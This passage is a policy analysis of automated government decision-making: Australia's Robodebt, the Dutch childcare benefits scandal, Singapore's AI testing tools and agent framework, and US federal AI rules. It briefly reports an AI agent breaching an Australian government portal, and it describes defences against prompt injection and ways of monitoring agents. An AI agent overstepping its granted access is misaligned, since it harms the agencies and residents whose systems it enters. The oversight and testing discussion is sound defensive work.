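If no outside authority can order a government to withdraw a faulty system, the country's own courts, ombudsmen, legislators and journalists have to stop it. Two scandals in rich democracies show how long that can take. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used a bad calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. In the Netherlands, the tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often over small errors or because it wrongly suspected fraud.

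In both scandals, governments were trying to save money and catch fraud at home, not racing other countries to adopt AI. Robodebt relied on arithmetic that a person could do by hand. The cases therefore bear only on whether weak safeguards lead to avoidable harm, not on whether international rivalry leads to weak safeguards.

### How Robodebt turned irregular pay into debt

Unemployment benefit and similar payments in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office's records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how the Department of Human Services used these totals to check people's reported income between July 2015 and November 2019. The system spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the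 figures differed, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update them. If the person did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system treated the averages as correct and issued a debt. The department could then take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts.

Averaging does no harm to someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, ignores the first A$100 of earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar above that. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work, truthfully reports no earnings and receives the full benefit. Her employer's tax record shows A$19,500 for the year, which averages A$750 a fortnight.

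| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$750 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$500 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$2,275 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$4,225 |

The department could add a 10 per cent recovery fee, which would bring the demand to A$4,647.50. She owes nothing.

Real cases were much like this one. *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman (Glenn, 2017), describes a casual security guard, "Mr S", who said he claimed benefits only when he had no work. Mr S confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was the right total for the year. The system averaged it and charged him A$3,777.43, which the department cut to zero after he gave more detail about his earnings. Averaging sometimes worked in people's favour too. The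 department told Glenn that it had never modelled how many debts would be too high or too low.

### From 20,000 reviews a year to 783,000

Before Robodebt, data matching turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest, and could require employers to hand over pay records. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, nearly forty times as many as staff had previously done. It made this affordable by automating the letters and much of the calculation, and by making recipients find the evidence themselves instead of asking employers for records.

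This reversed the burden of proof, because a person who could not disprove the debt had to pay it. The tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years, but the reviews went back to 2010–11, and some employers had since closed. Some people had moved and never saw the first letter, so they learned of the debt from a collection agency. In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department sent more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. At that rate, each month of delay in stopping the scheme meant nearly 90,000 more notices.

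### Legal advice and the drive for savings

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, and it did not mention averaging. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes a later Royal Commission's finding that Morrison "chose not to inquire" why the advice had changed.

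Cabinet approved the plan as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Morrison had promised to be a "welfare cop", and an official's notes of a January meeting with him include the words "Integrity package by Budget". The Royal Commission found that a "pervasive sense of pressure" spread down through management. This is some evidence for the claim that targets lead officials to weaken safeguards, although the target was for savings and had nothing to do with other countries.

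Accounts of the scheme's size differ because they count different people. Beach and Murphy both report, from figures that emerged in court, that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In his statement on the inquiry, the prime minister put the number of victims at more than 500,000 (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The class action covered about 648,000 people, but many of them had debts that the department had calculated from their own payslips or bank statements.

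The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the commission also identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices. The settlement that Beach approved includes a category for bereaved people who became ill after such a death.

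### The Dutch scandal: scoring, law and conduct

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax authority interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit for that year. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed.

Suppose childcare costs €14,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €12,000 and the parents should pay €2,000, but they can prove only €1,500 of their payments. If the benefit covered the same share of the €13,500 in proven costs, it would be €11,571 and the parents would have to repay €429. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €12,000.

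The tax authority also used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The model affected who came under suspicion, but it did not set the size of the debt.

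Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency, without establishing what each family had done wrong. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable payment plan. In March 2017 the benefits department's legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the department had acted wrongly towards the families who used the agency and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice.

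The law and the officials who applied it explain most of the severity of the harm, and the risk model helps explain why the burden fell unequally. The all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families if officials had picked them without the model. Under a proportionate rule, a gap of €500 would have cost a family a few hundred euros, though the model would still have sent foreign citizens to inspectors more often.

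A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed legislators and administrative judges as well as ministers and officials. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

### Would human review have helped?

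In both scandals, people reviewed cases and still got them wrong, even though human review is the usual remedy for automated errors. In Robodebt's first year, before the online system was ready, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Because the formula itself was unlawful, applying it by hand produced the same unlawful debts as applying it by computer. Dutch officials checked the applications that the model rated high-risk, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they were not told why an application had scored high.

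Two of Glenn's cases show why the evidence had to be checked carefully. "Ms D", a casual worker with three employers, asked online for a reassessment of a debt of A$2,203.24. She said she got a text message at 2 am the next day saying that the decision stood. When a specialist later worked through her payslips, the debt fell to A$332.21. "Ms H" had left her job in November 2010 and sent in bank statements and a contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. Her debt of A$5,874.53 went to a collection agency before the department finally reduced it to zero.

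Experiments suggest that officials do not always defer to a computer, but may do so selectively. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. In the first study, of 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, of 904 people, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

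The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade. The studies compared advice from an algorithm with advice from an expert, so they cannot show that people check either kind well.

Newer research gives more reason to doubt human oversight. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI system's recommendations as often as those of a system designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working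 with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task.

In Robodebt, an official with a set of payslips could calculate a debt far more accurately than a system with one annual figure. Human review would probably have prevented many false debts if reviewers had been required to obtain pay records and free to reject the system's income average. If each review took two hours, 783,000 reviews would occupy about 950 full-time staff for a year. The government could have afforded that for a scheme meant to save A$340 million a year, but proper reviews would also have cancelled many of the debts behind the expected saving. Reviewers could not have fixed the Dutch rule, which a court had approved.

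### Efficiency, trust and control

Voters may not punish a government for careless automation, because they may notice the benefits first. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions. Some descriptions had officials doing the work, and others had AI doing routine parts more efficiently. A third set added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

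Reading about efficient AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also increased people's sense that they were losing control, from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description also mentioned a risk, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4. Between 66 and 71 per cent of the participants who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

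A minister who polls voters soon after a successful launch might therefore see only the rise in trust. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger "failure by success", because early gains encourage wider use before people notice what they have given up. But the experiment measured reactions to short hypothetical texts, and real users may care more about whether their own claim is approved. It also did not test whether a good appeals process would restore the sense of control.

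### How long it took to stop

Both ombudsmen reported serious problems more than two years before the central practice ended.

| Event | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal legal warning | Late 2014 | March 2017 |
| Ombudsman's report | April 2017 | August 2017 |
| End of the central practice | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Main inquiry report | July 2023 | December 2020 |
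| Gravest consequence for those responsible | Corruption findings against two officials, 2026 | Resignation of the cabinet, January 2021 |

By the end of 2016, Australian journalists and welfare groups were heavily criticising Robodebt. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, responded with a media strategy that used information about individual recipients, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. Glenn's report recommended clearer letters, more help for recipients and a slower rollout. But it accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held, which made the scheme look repairable. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation that led to Glenn's report.

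By the end of May 2017, tribunals had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. People who challenged their debts could win, but the department kept sending the same demands to people who did not challenge them. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

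In the Netherlands, the Council of State contributed to the problem by upholding the all-or-nothing rule in court for years. It abandoned the rule in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it should have done so sooner. By the time it abandoned the rule, reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had spent a long time getting documents from the tax authority. Parents had found it hard to defend themselves partly because officials gave them incomplete files.

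Compensation also depended on which documents were available. In 2021 Murphy approved a Robodebt settlement of A$112 million. He had seen little evidence that ministers or officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the case. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, which Beach approved in June 2026. The two settlements total up to A$660.5 million, on top of refunds of the money the government had collected.

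Taxpayers bear that cost. In terms of the rush-or-test model, the people who made the decisions suffered little of the harm. Morrison moved to another ministry in September 2015, two months after Robodebt began, and became prime minister three years later. SBS reports that the anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the inquiry had referred to it, and that this decision was reversed after the commission's head was found to have mishandled a conflict of interest. The commission eventually cleared four of the six, including Morrison. It found that Wilson and another official, Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but referred neither to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

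The political consequences were greater in the Netherlands than in Australia, but they did not last. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election that was already due. Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed on as prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The Data Protection Authority fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, a transfer of public money within the state.

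Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body with the power to audit these systems. In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for such a law in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). The European Union has adopted duties for high-risk AI, but the Australian proposal is usefully broader because it covers automation in general. A law confined to AI might not apply to a system that only divides a year's pay into 26 equal fortnightly amounts.

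## Singapore: shared tools for testing government AI

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) told Singapore's parliament in May that AI tools are tested for safety and accuracy before officials use them. By contrast, the department that ran Robodebt never estimated how many of its debts would be wrong. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds many of the testing tools once and offers them to every ministry. If this makes testing quicker, an agency that tests carefully loses less time, which was one of the four remedies in the rush-or-test model.

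Ministers in Singapore face some of the same pressure as those in the Gulf. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*, the digital minister said in Mandarin that other countries were pressing ahead with AI and that Singapore would eventually fall behind if it did not move fast enough.

### Wide use, mostly for office work

Singapore's public service employs about 158,000 people in 16 ministries and more than 50 other public bodies, according to The Straits Times' *More than 150,000 public officers to receive AI, data training*. MDDI reported that by November 2025 about 80 per cent of these employees had used Pair, the government's general chatbot, and that staff had built more than 20,000 chatbots of their own for tasks such as answering colleagues' questions about procurement. Almost 70 per cent regularly used AI tools to analyse information, prepare drafts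 and process documents, MDDI (2026) said in August.

Residents can use chat.gov.sg, a chatbot that has been in public testing since July. It answers in any of the four official languages, basing its answers on government websites and linking to them. GovTech and the Public Service Division said it would not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*.

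The government has been slower with AI agents. In November 2025, MDDI (2025) promised a "careful approach" because agents' mistakes could cascade. Eleven months later, agencies were still running trials, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Singapore is therefore good evidence that a government can quickly adopt tools whose output an official checks, but much weaker evidence that it can adopt agents as quickly.

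When a member of parliament asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI, MDDI replied that a count of systems would not be a meaningful measure of progress. Not using a count avoids the main fault of a speed target, because no agency gains by launching a weak system to raise the total. But the reply also leaves parliament without a list of systems to ask about. The government could publish such a list without setting a target for the number of systems.

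### How the shared tools work

GovTech's PlatformAI lets agencies build, test and run AI applications in one secure place. It offers commercial language models that GovTech has approved, with built-in filters called Sentinel, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. A companion tool, Litmus, tests applications for safety and security problems. Developers can connect Litmus to their software release process so that the tests run automatically and often, according to GovTech's product page.

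Sentinel checks the model's inputs and outputs while people are using the application. It looks for abusive language, personal data, invented content and "prompt injection" (instructions that an attacker hides in a text to make the model misbehave). One of its filters, LionGuard 2, is trained on local speech. A GovTech data scientist told GovInsider that Western companies' filters fall short in Singapore because people mix languages and use Singlish, the local form of English (GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*).

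According to GovTech, each filter gives a confidence score, and agencies can adjust the score at which it acts. Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful. A strict setting might catch 95 of the harmful messages but also block 1 per cent of the rest, or 999 harmless messages. A looser setting might catch only 80 but block about 100 harmless messages. An agency that wants fewer complaints will prefer the looser setting, so agencies that share a tool may still apply different standards.

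These tools are best at finding faults that many applications share. If an agency's website gives an outdated income limit for a housing grant, a chatbot that repeats it could pass every filter. Only officials who know the grant's rules can write a test that would catch the mistake. Litmus lets agencies add their own scenarios, but agency staff still have to spend time on them.

Security testing is the clearest example of how sharing can save time. GovTech is developing AI that attacks the government's own systems to find weaknesses. About 2,000 of these systems hold citizens' data and transactions. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said in The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026) that a manual test can take a couple of months. At two months each, testing all 2,000 once a year would need more than 330 teams working full-time. Goh also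 said that a system tested yearly is "only secure once a year", whereas automated tests can run continuously.

### One project from trial to wider release

GovTech's introduction of coding agents, which write and change software, is the best-documented case of an agent moving through these checks. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) reports that in the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on low-risk systems. GovTech also blocked connections to external tools, so a confused or hijacked agent could do little damage.

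During that phase GovTech set up central logging and monitoring, and a safe way to connect agents to approved external tools. It attacked the system to test the safeguards. It also fixed early technical faults and reduced the mental effort for the people who approved the agents' actions. Reducing that effort matters because tired reviewers are more likely to approve everything.

The decision to widen access seems to have rested on a judgement that these controls were ready. Rajah & Tann mention no pass mark, such as a share of successful attacks above which GovTech would delay wider access. MDDI's replies to parliament give figures for how many officials use AI but not for how often it makes mistakes. Outsiders can see that GovTech tests its systems but can't tell how strict the tests are.

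Coding is also an easier place to start than permits or benefits, because engineers can usually restore an earlier version of a program. GovTech is preparing a riskier next step, a suite called AI Assistant Desk that would give every public employee a personal agent. The Star reported in June that some officials were testing it before a wider release planned for later in 2026. A registry will record who owns each agent and what it does. GovTech could also forbid agents to delete files or e-mail people outside the government, and these limits would stay in place if an agency switched to another company's AI.

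### The January 2026 framework for agents

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), another government agency, published guidance for any organisation that uses agents. Teo launched it in Davos, Switzerland, and the announcement called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026)). Governments can therefore also compete to be first with safeguards, at least with published guidance.

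The table summarises the four parts of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and applies them to an imagined agent that handles work permits.

| Part | What IMDA recommends | What it could mean for a permit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the agent | The fewest tools and data it needs, set procedures, and a way to take it offline | It can read the immigration register but not change it |
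| Human responsibility | Clear duties for leaders, developers, security staff and users; human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions | An official approves every refusal |
| Technical controls | Tests of the whole task, gradual release, logs and alerts | Testers check that it consulted the right records, even if its answer was correct |
| User duties | Information about what the agent may do and whom to contact; training for staff | Applicants can reach a person, and staff still practise deciding cases themselves |

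IMDA adds that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It also recommends running the same tests many times with small changes, because an agent may behave differently when it repeats a task.

The part on users needs care when the user is a resident. IMDA lists double-checking all the information an agent provides as one example of a user's responsibility. That is reasonable for an employee with access to the records, but a benefit applicant may have no way to check. An agency could then blame the applicant for relying on the agency's own agent, much as Robodebt made recipients disprove their debts. IMDA recommends a human contact for people dissatisfied with a decision, but that contact may have no power to change it.

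The framework does not bind companies or the government. Compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026). Singapore has no law specifically on the use of AI (Mayer Brown, 2026). But public agencies must follow the government's own rules on procurement, governance and security, and MDDI (2026) says that technical and contractual protections for government data are mandatory. The government can change these rules without a vote in parliament.

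In May Sylvia Lim, an opposition member of parliament, asked what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) described the framework as guidance. By October, after it became public that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government portal, Teo said the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports that these could include "independently verifiable evidence" that safety measures work.

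IMDA released its starter kit for testing agents that month, nine months after the framework. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026). Organisations that adopted agents in the meantime were advised to test them but had no official kit for doing so.

### Why approving an agent once is not enough

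Government agencies usually check a technology project at set moments. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies. Data protection and security units became involved when a project began, used new data, gained a feature or moved to a new stage. Officials did not generally regard oversight as a continuing task after approval.

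An agent can behave differently without any of those events, for example if its supplier updates the model or applicants begin to send a type of document that was not in the tests. Agents also take far more actions than a separate unit can review. Suppose each of Singapore's 158,000 officials had an agent that took 20 actions a day, and a tenth of those needed approval. A central team would receive 316,000 requests a day and, at one minute each, would need about 660 reviewers. If officials approved their own agents' actions, each would have two requests a day.

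Schmitz and colleagues therefore conclude that the departments using agents must do much of the oversight themselves. They also want to keep some central oversight, because working with an agent may influence the judgement of the people who supervise it. The study is small, and its participants had all taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so it cannot show how common these problems are outside Germany.

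More frequent approvals by the same compliance units might backfire. Some of the German officials described the process as adversarial and said they cut back projects before the units saw them. Projects went better when compliance specialists joined the team from the start. Singapore has a similar arrangement, with about 1,600 GovTech engineers working inside other agencies.

IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale. It recommends automatic alerts, for example when an agent tries to open a database it has no permission to use, and, in serious cases, halting the agent until a person has reviewed the problem. Alerts catch forbidden actions much more reliably than wrong decisions. To find wrong decisions, officials have to re-examine enough finished cases. If a model update raises an agent's error rate from 1 to 3 per cent, checking 100 cases would typically find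 one error before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking 1,000 cases would find about 10 and 30, which is unlikely to be chance.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviews every three or six months and rules that take effect automatically when a warning sign appears. For instance, an agency might decide that an agent can no longer prepare refusals if more than 2 per cent of those sampled are wrong. Setting that figure in advance makes it harder for a manager with a deadline to explain away a bad result. Xavier has not tested the proposal, but Singapore's registry and central logs would provide much of the information it needs.

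### Who checks GovTech?

GovTech built Pair, is spreading AI across the public service, and supplies the tools that test it. Its chairman, Chng Kai Fong, is also the top civil servant for digital development and for cybersecurity, according to The Business Times' *GovTech retrenches 93 staff in first phase of agency's 2-year workforce transformation*. Abu Dhabi's AI officers are also responsible for both adoption and governance. Singapore's arrangement lets GovTech fix a fault everywhere at once, but an official who thinks a release is premature has to persuade the people who want it to go ahead.

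Members of parliament ask good questions about government AI but often get general answers. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and the opposition is too small to force a ministry to publish its test results. Almost all the evidence of success therefore comes from the government.

Teo told parliament in October that no agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised AI agent, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Australian agency did not know about its own breach until OpenAI told it. The reporting channels Teo described are also for cyber incidents, so they might not pick up an agent that wrongly refused fifty permits without leaking data or breaking into anything. The government is considering whether it needs further reporting arrangements, and it would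 be useful for these to cover wrongful decisions.

### What other governments could copy

The cheapest part for other governments to copy is GovTech's staged release of its coding agents, which starts with its own employees, on low-risk systems only, and allows no external tools until the controls exist. This takes time but little money. IMDA's framework is free to use, and GovTech has made LionGuard 2 openly available, though a country with different languages would have to train its own version. Sentinel as a whole is open only to Singapore's public officers and government applications.

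Staff are the main expense. GovTech has about 3,900 employees, or about one for every 40 public officers. At that ratio, a government with a million officials would need nearly 25,000. It could manage with far fewer for testing alone, because a shared test costs little more to run for a hundred agencies than for ten. It would be harder to cut the number of engineers who help each agency write its own tests. Even GovTech lacks some of the skills it needs. In July it began a restructuring that will affect 7 to 9 per cent of its workforce, because it wants to build critical systems itself and rely less on suppliers.

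Federal countries would also find it harder to make every agency use one platform, but they could require common tests and let agencies choose their own software. Australia has taken a step in this direction. Its guidance on AI agents, written specifically for public agencies, advises continuous evaluation and keeps an existing technical standard for AI in force (Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*).

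Small states that cannot afford an agency like GovTech could share the work of testing. Singapore leads a working group on AI governance in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members could pool test cases for attacks, privacy leaks and regional languages. Each government would still have to write tests for its own permit and benefit rules, and pay people to keep them up to date.

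## US and Canadian rules on testing before use

The United States and Canada require government agencies to assess risky AI systems before using them, whereas Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. The American requirement is in memorandum M-25-21, which also directs agencies to accelerate their use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued the memorandum on 3 April 2025, after a January executive order whose stated policy was to sustain America's "global AI dominance". Competition with other countries is therefore one declared motive, but the last three administrations have all made adoption a priority, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

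### What M-25-21 requires

Each civilian agency must appoint a chief AI officer and write an AI strategy. The main safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. The OMB memorandum defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety, as quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. An agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system for harm, train staff, provide a fail-safe, let people appeal and collect users' feedback.

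Agencies had until 3 April 2026, a year in all, to comply, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements by then. On paper this is stronger than anything in the UAE's announcements, which set a date for launching agents but no date for withdrawing untested ones.

The rules allow two formal exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation". The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish it. Small, short pilots are also exempt, although agencies should still follow the practices where they can.

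The Trump administration kept most of these safeguards from the Biden administration's memorandum. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the administration strengthened one by requiring agencies to publish their waivers. A government that wants to dominate AI may keep its testing rules, though it may still apply them loosely.

### What agencies did at the deadline

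Reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had complied, some had reclassified their systems, and others had published nothing.

| Agency | Position shortly after the April 2026 deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the required practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
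| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| NASA | Had not completed an independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
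| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs had the most encouraging result, because its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four systems, which suggests that the duty to stop had some effect. But the department filled in the entries itself, and an entry recording that a test took place does not show how well the system performed.

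Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses, and the law did not require anyone outside it to confirm that the unreported ones had stopped in the meantime. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with January's. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the reader had been in operation since September 2025, and had also deleted the answers about safeguards.

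ICE also stopped using its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The department gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the memorandum led to the decision.

The Treasury's tax inspector general audited five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select cases, and found problems that an inventory alone would not reveal. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests (ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026)). Staff said they had checked the data, but all five systems drew on a data warehouse whose web page carries a warning against using it in place of the original records for operational decisions. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after its deadline for stopping any system without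 one.

### Choosing the label

The memorandum's safeguards depend on each agency's decision about whether its own systems are high-impact. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, and labelled 12 per cent of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They put another 110 uses, about one for every four labelled high-impact, in a new category for uses that OMB's guidance presumes to be high-impact but that the agency has decided are not.

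Under the Biden administration's similar categories, the share was about 16 per cent. Part of the fall is due to NASA, which began to report hundreds of research projects in 2025. Without NASA, the share would be nearly 14 per cent. The number of uses subject to the stricter rules still rose from roughly 340 to 430.

Differences between agencies are harder to explain. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, but at Homeland Security's rate of 23 per cent it would have labelled about 100. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that the department no longer applies the stricter label to a tool that analyses data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. Many of its other uses may well be harmless, but the department did not answer questions about how it classified them.

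Much of the disagreement is over the words "principal basis". Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applicants and an official reads only the top 50 applications. The ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 950 people, but an agency could still say that the official makes the decision and the ranking only helps. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

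In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026)). ICE, however, had labelled its own résumé-screening tool high-impact, then retired it within months of its launch.

An agency that reports no high-impact uses may still have some. The Small Business Administration reported none in April. In September its inspector general concluded that it needed an AI governance board and better ways to classify such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

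### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services in plain language. The executive order behind it applies to online services that more than 100,000 people use in a year. It excludes tax filing and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. OMB has until 28 December to tell agencies how to connect the covered services.

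Like the UAE's Mira, the portal is meant to progress from answering questions to completing transactions. Blaze News' *Taxes, licenses, benefits* (2026) reports that, in an October test, the portal gave checklists and links but could not fill in or file a tax return. Medicare enrolment and passport renewal are due to move onto it before the end of 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal* (2026). The portal could therefore begin handling transactions before OMB issues its instructions.

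There is a good case for moving quickly. The White House estimates that Americans spend 10 billion hours a year on federal paperwork, and a portal that cut this by 1 per cent would save 100 million hours a year. The order also keeps telephone, postal and in-person services, so people can use those if the chatbot doesn't help them.

It is less clear which checks apply. The order requires the portal's AI to be "accurate, reliable, and transparent", and OMB could write tests for those qualities. M-25-21 also applies, but its main safeguards cover the portal only if it counts as high-impact. A chatbot that explains Medicare does not decide who gets it, and the Medicare agency makes that decision even when the portal submits the enrolment form. Officials could therefore argue that the chatbot's output is not a principal basis for anything.

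A wrong answer can still be expensive. People who enrol late in Medicare's medical insurance without a valid reason usually pay a premium 10 per cent higher for each full year they waited, for as long as they have the insurance. If the portal wrongly told someone who was still working that they could wait two years, that person could pay 20 per cent more for life. No agency would have refused them anything, and they could appeal only once they were charged the penalty.

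It is also unclear who would test for such mistakes. The Medicare agency knows the enrolment rules, but the General Services Administration (GSA) runs the portal with OMB and a White House design office. In April, GSA's AI inventory did not classify the agency's systems by risk.

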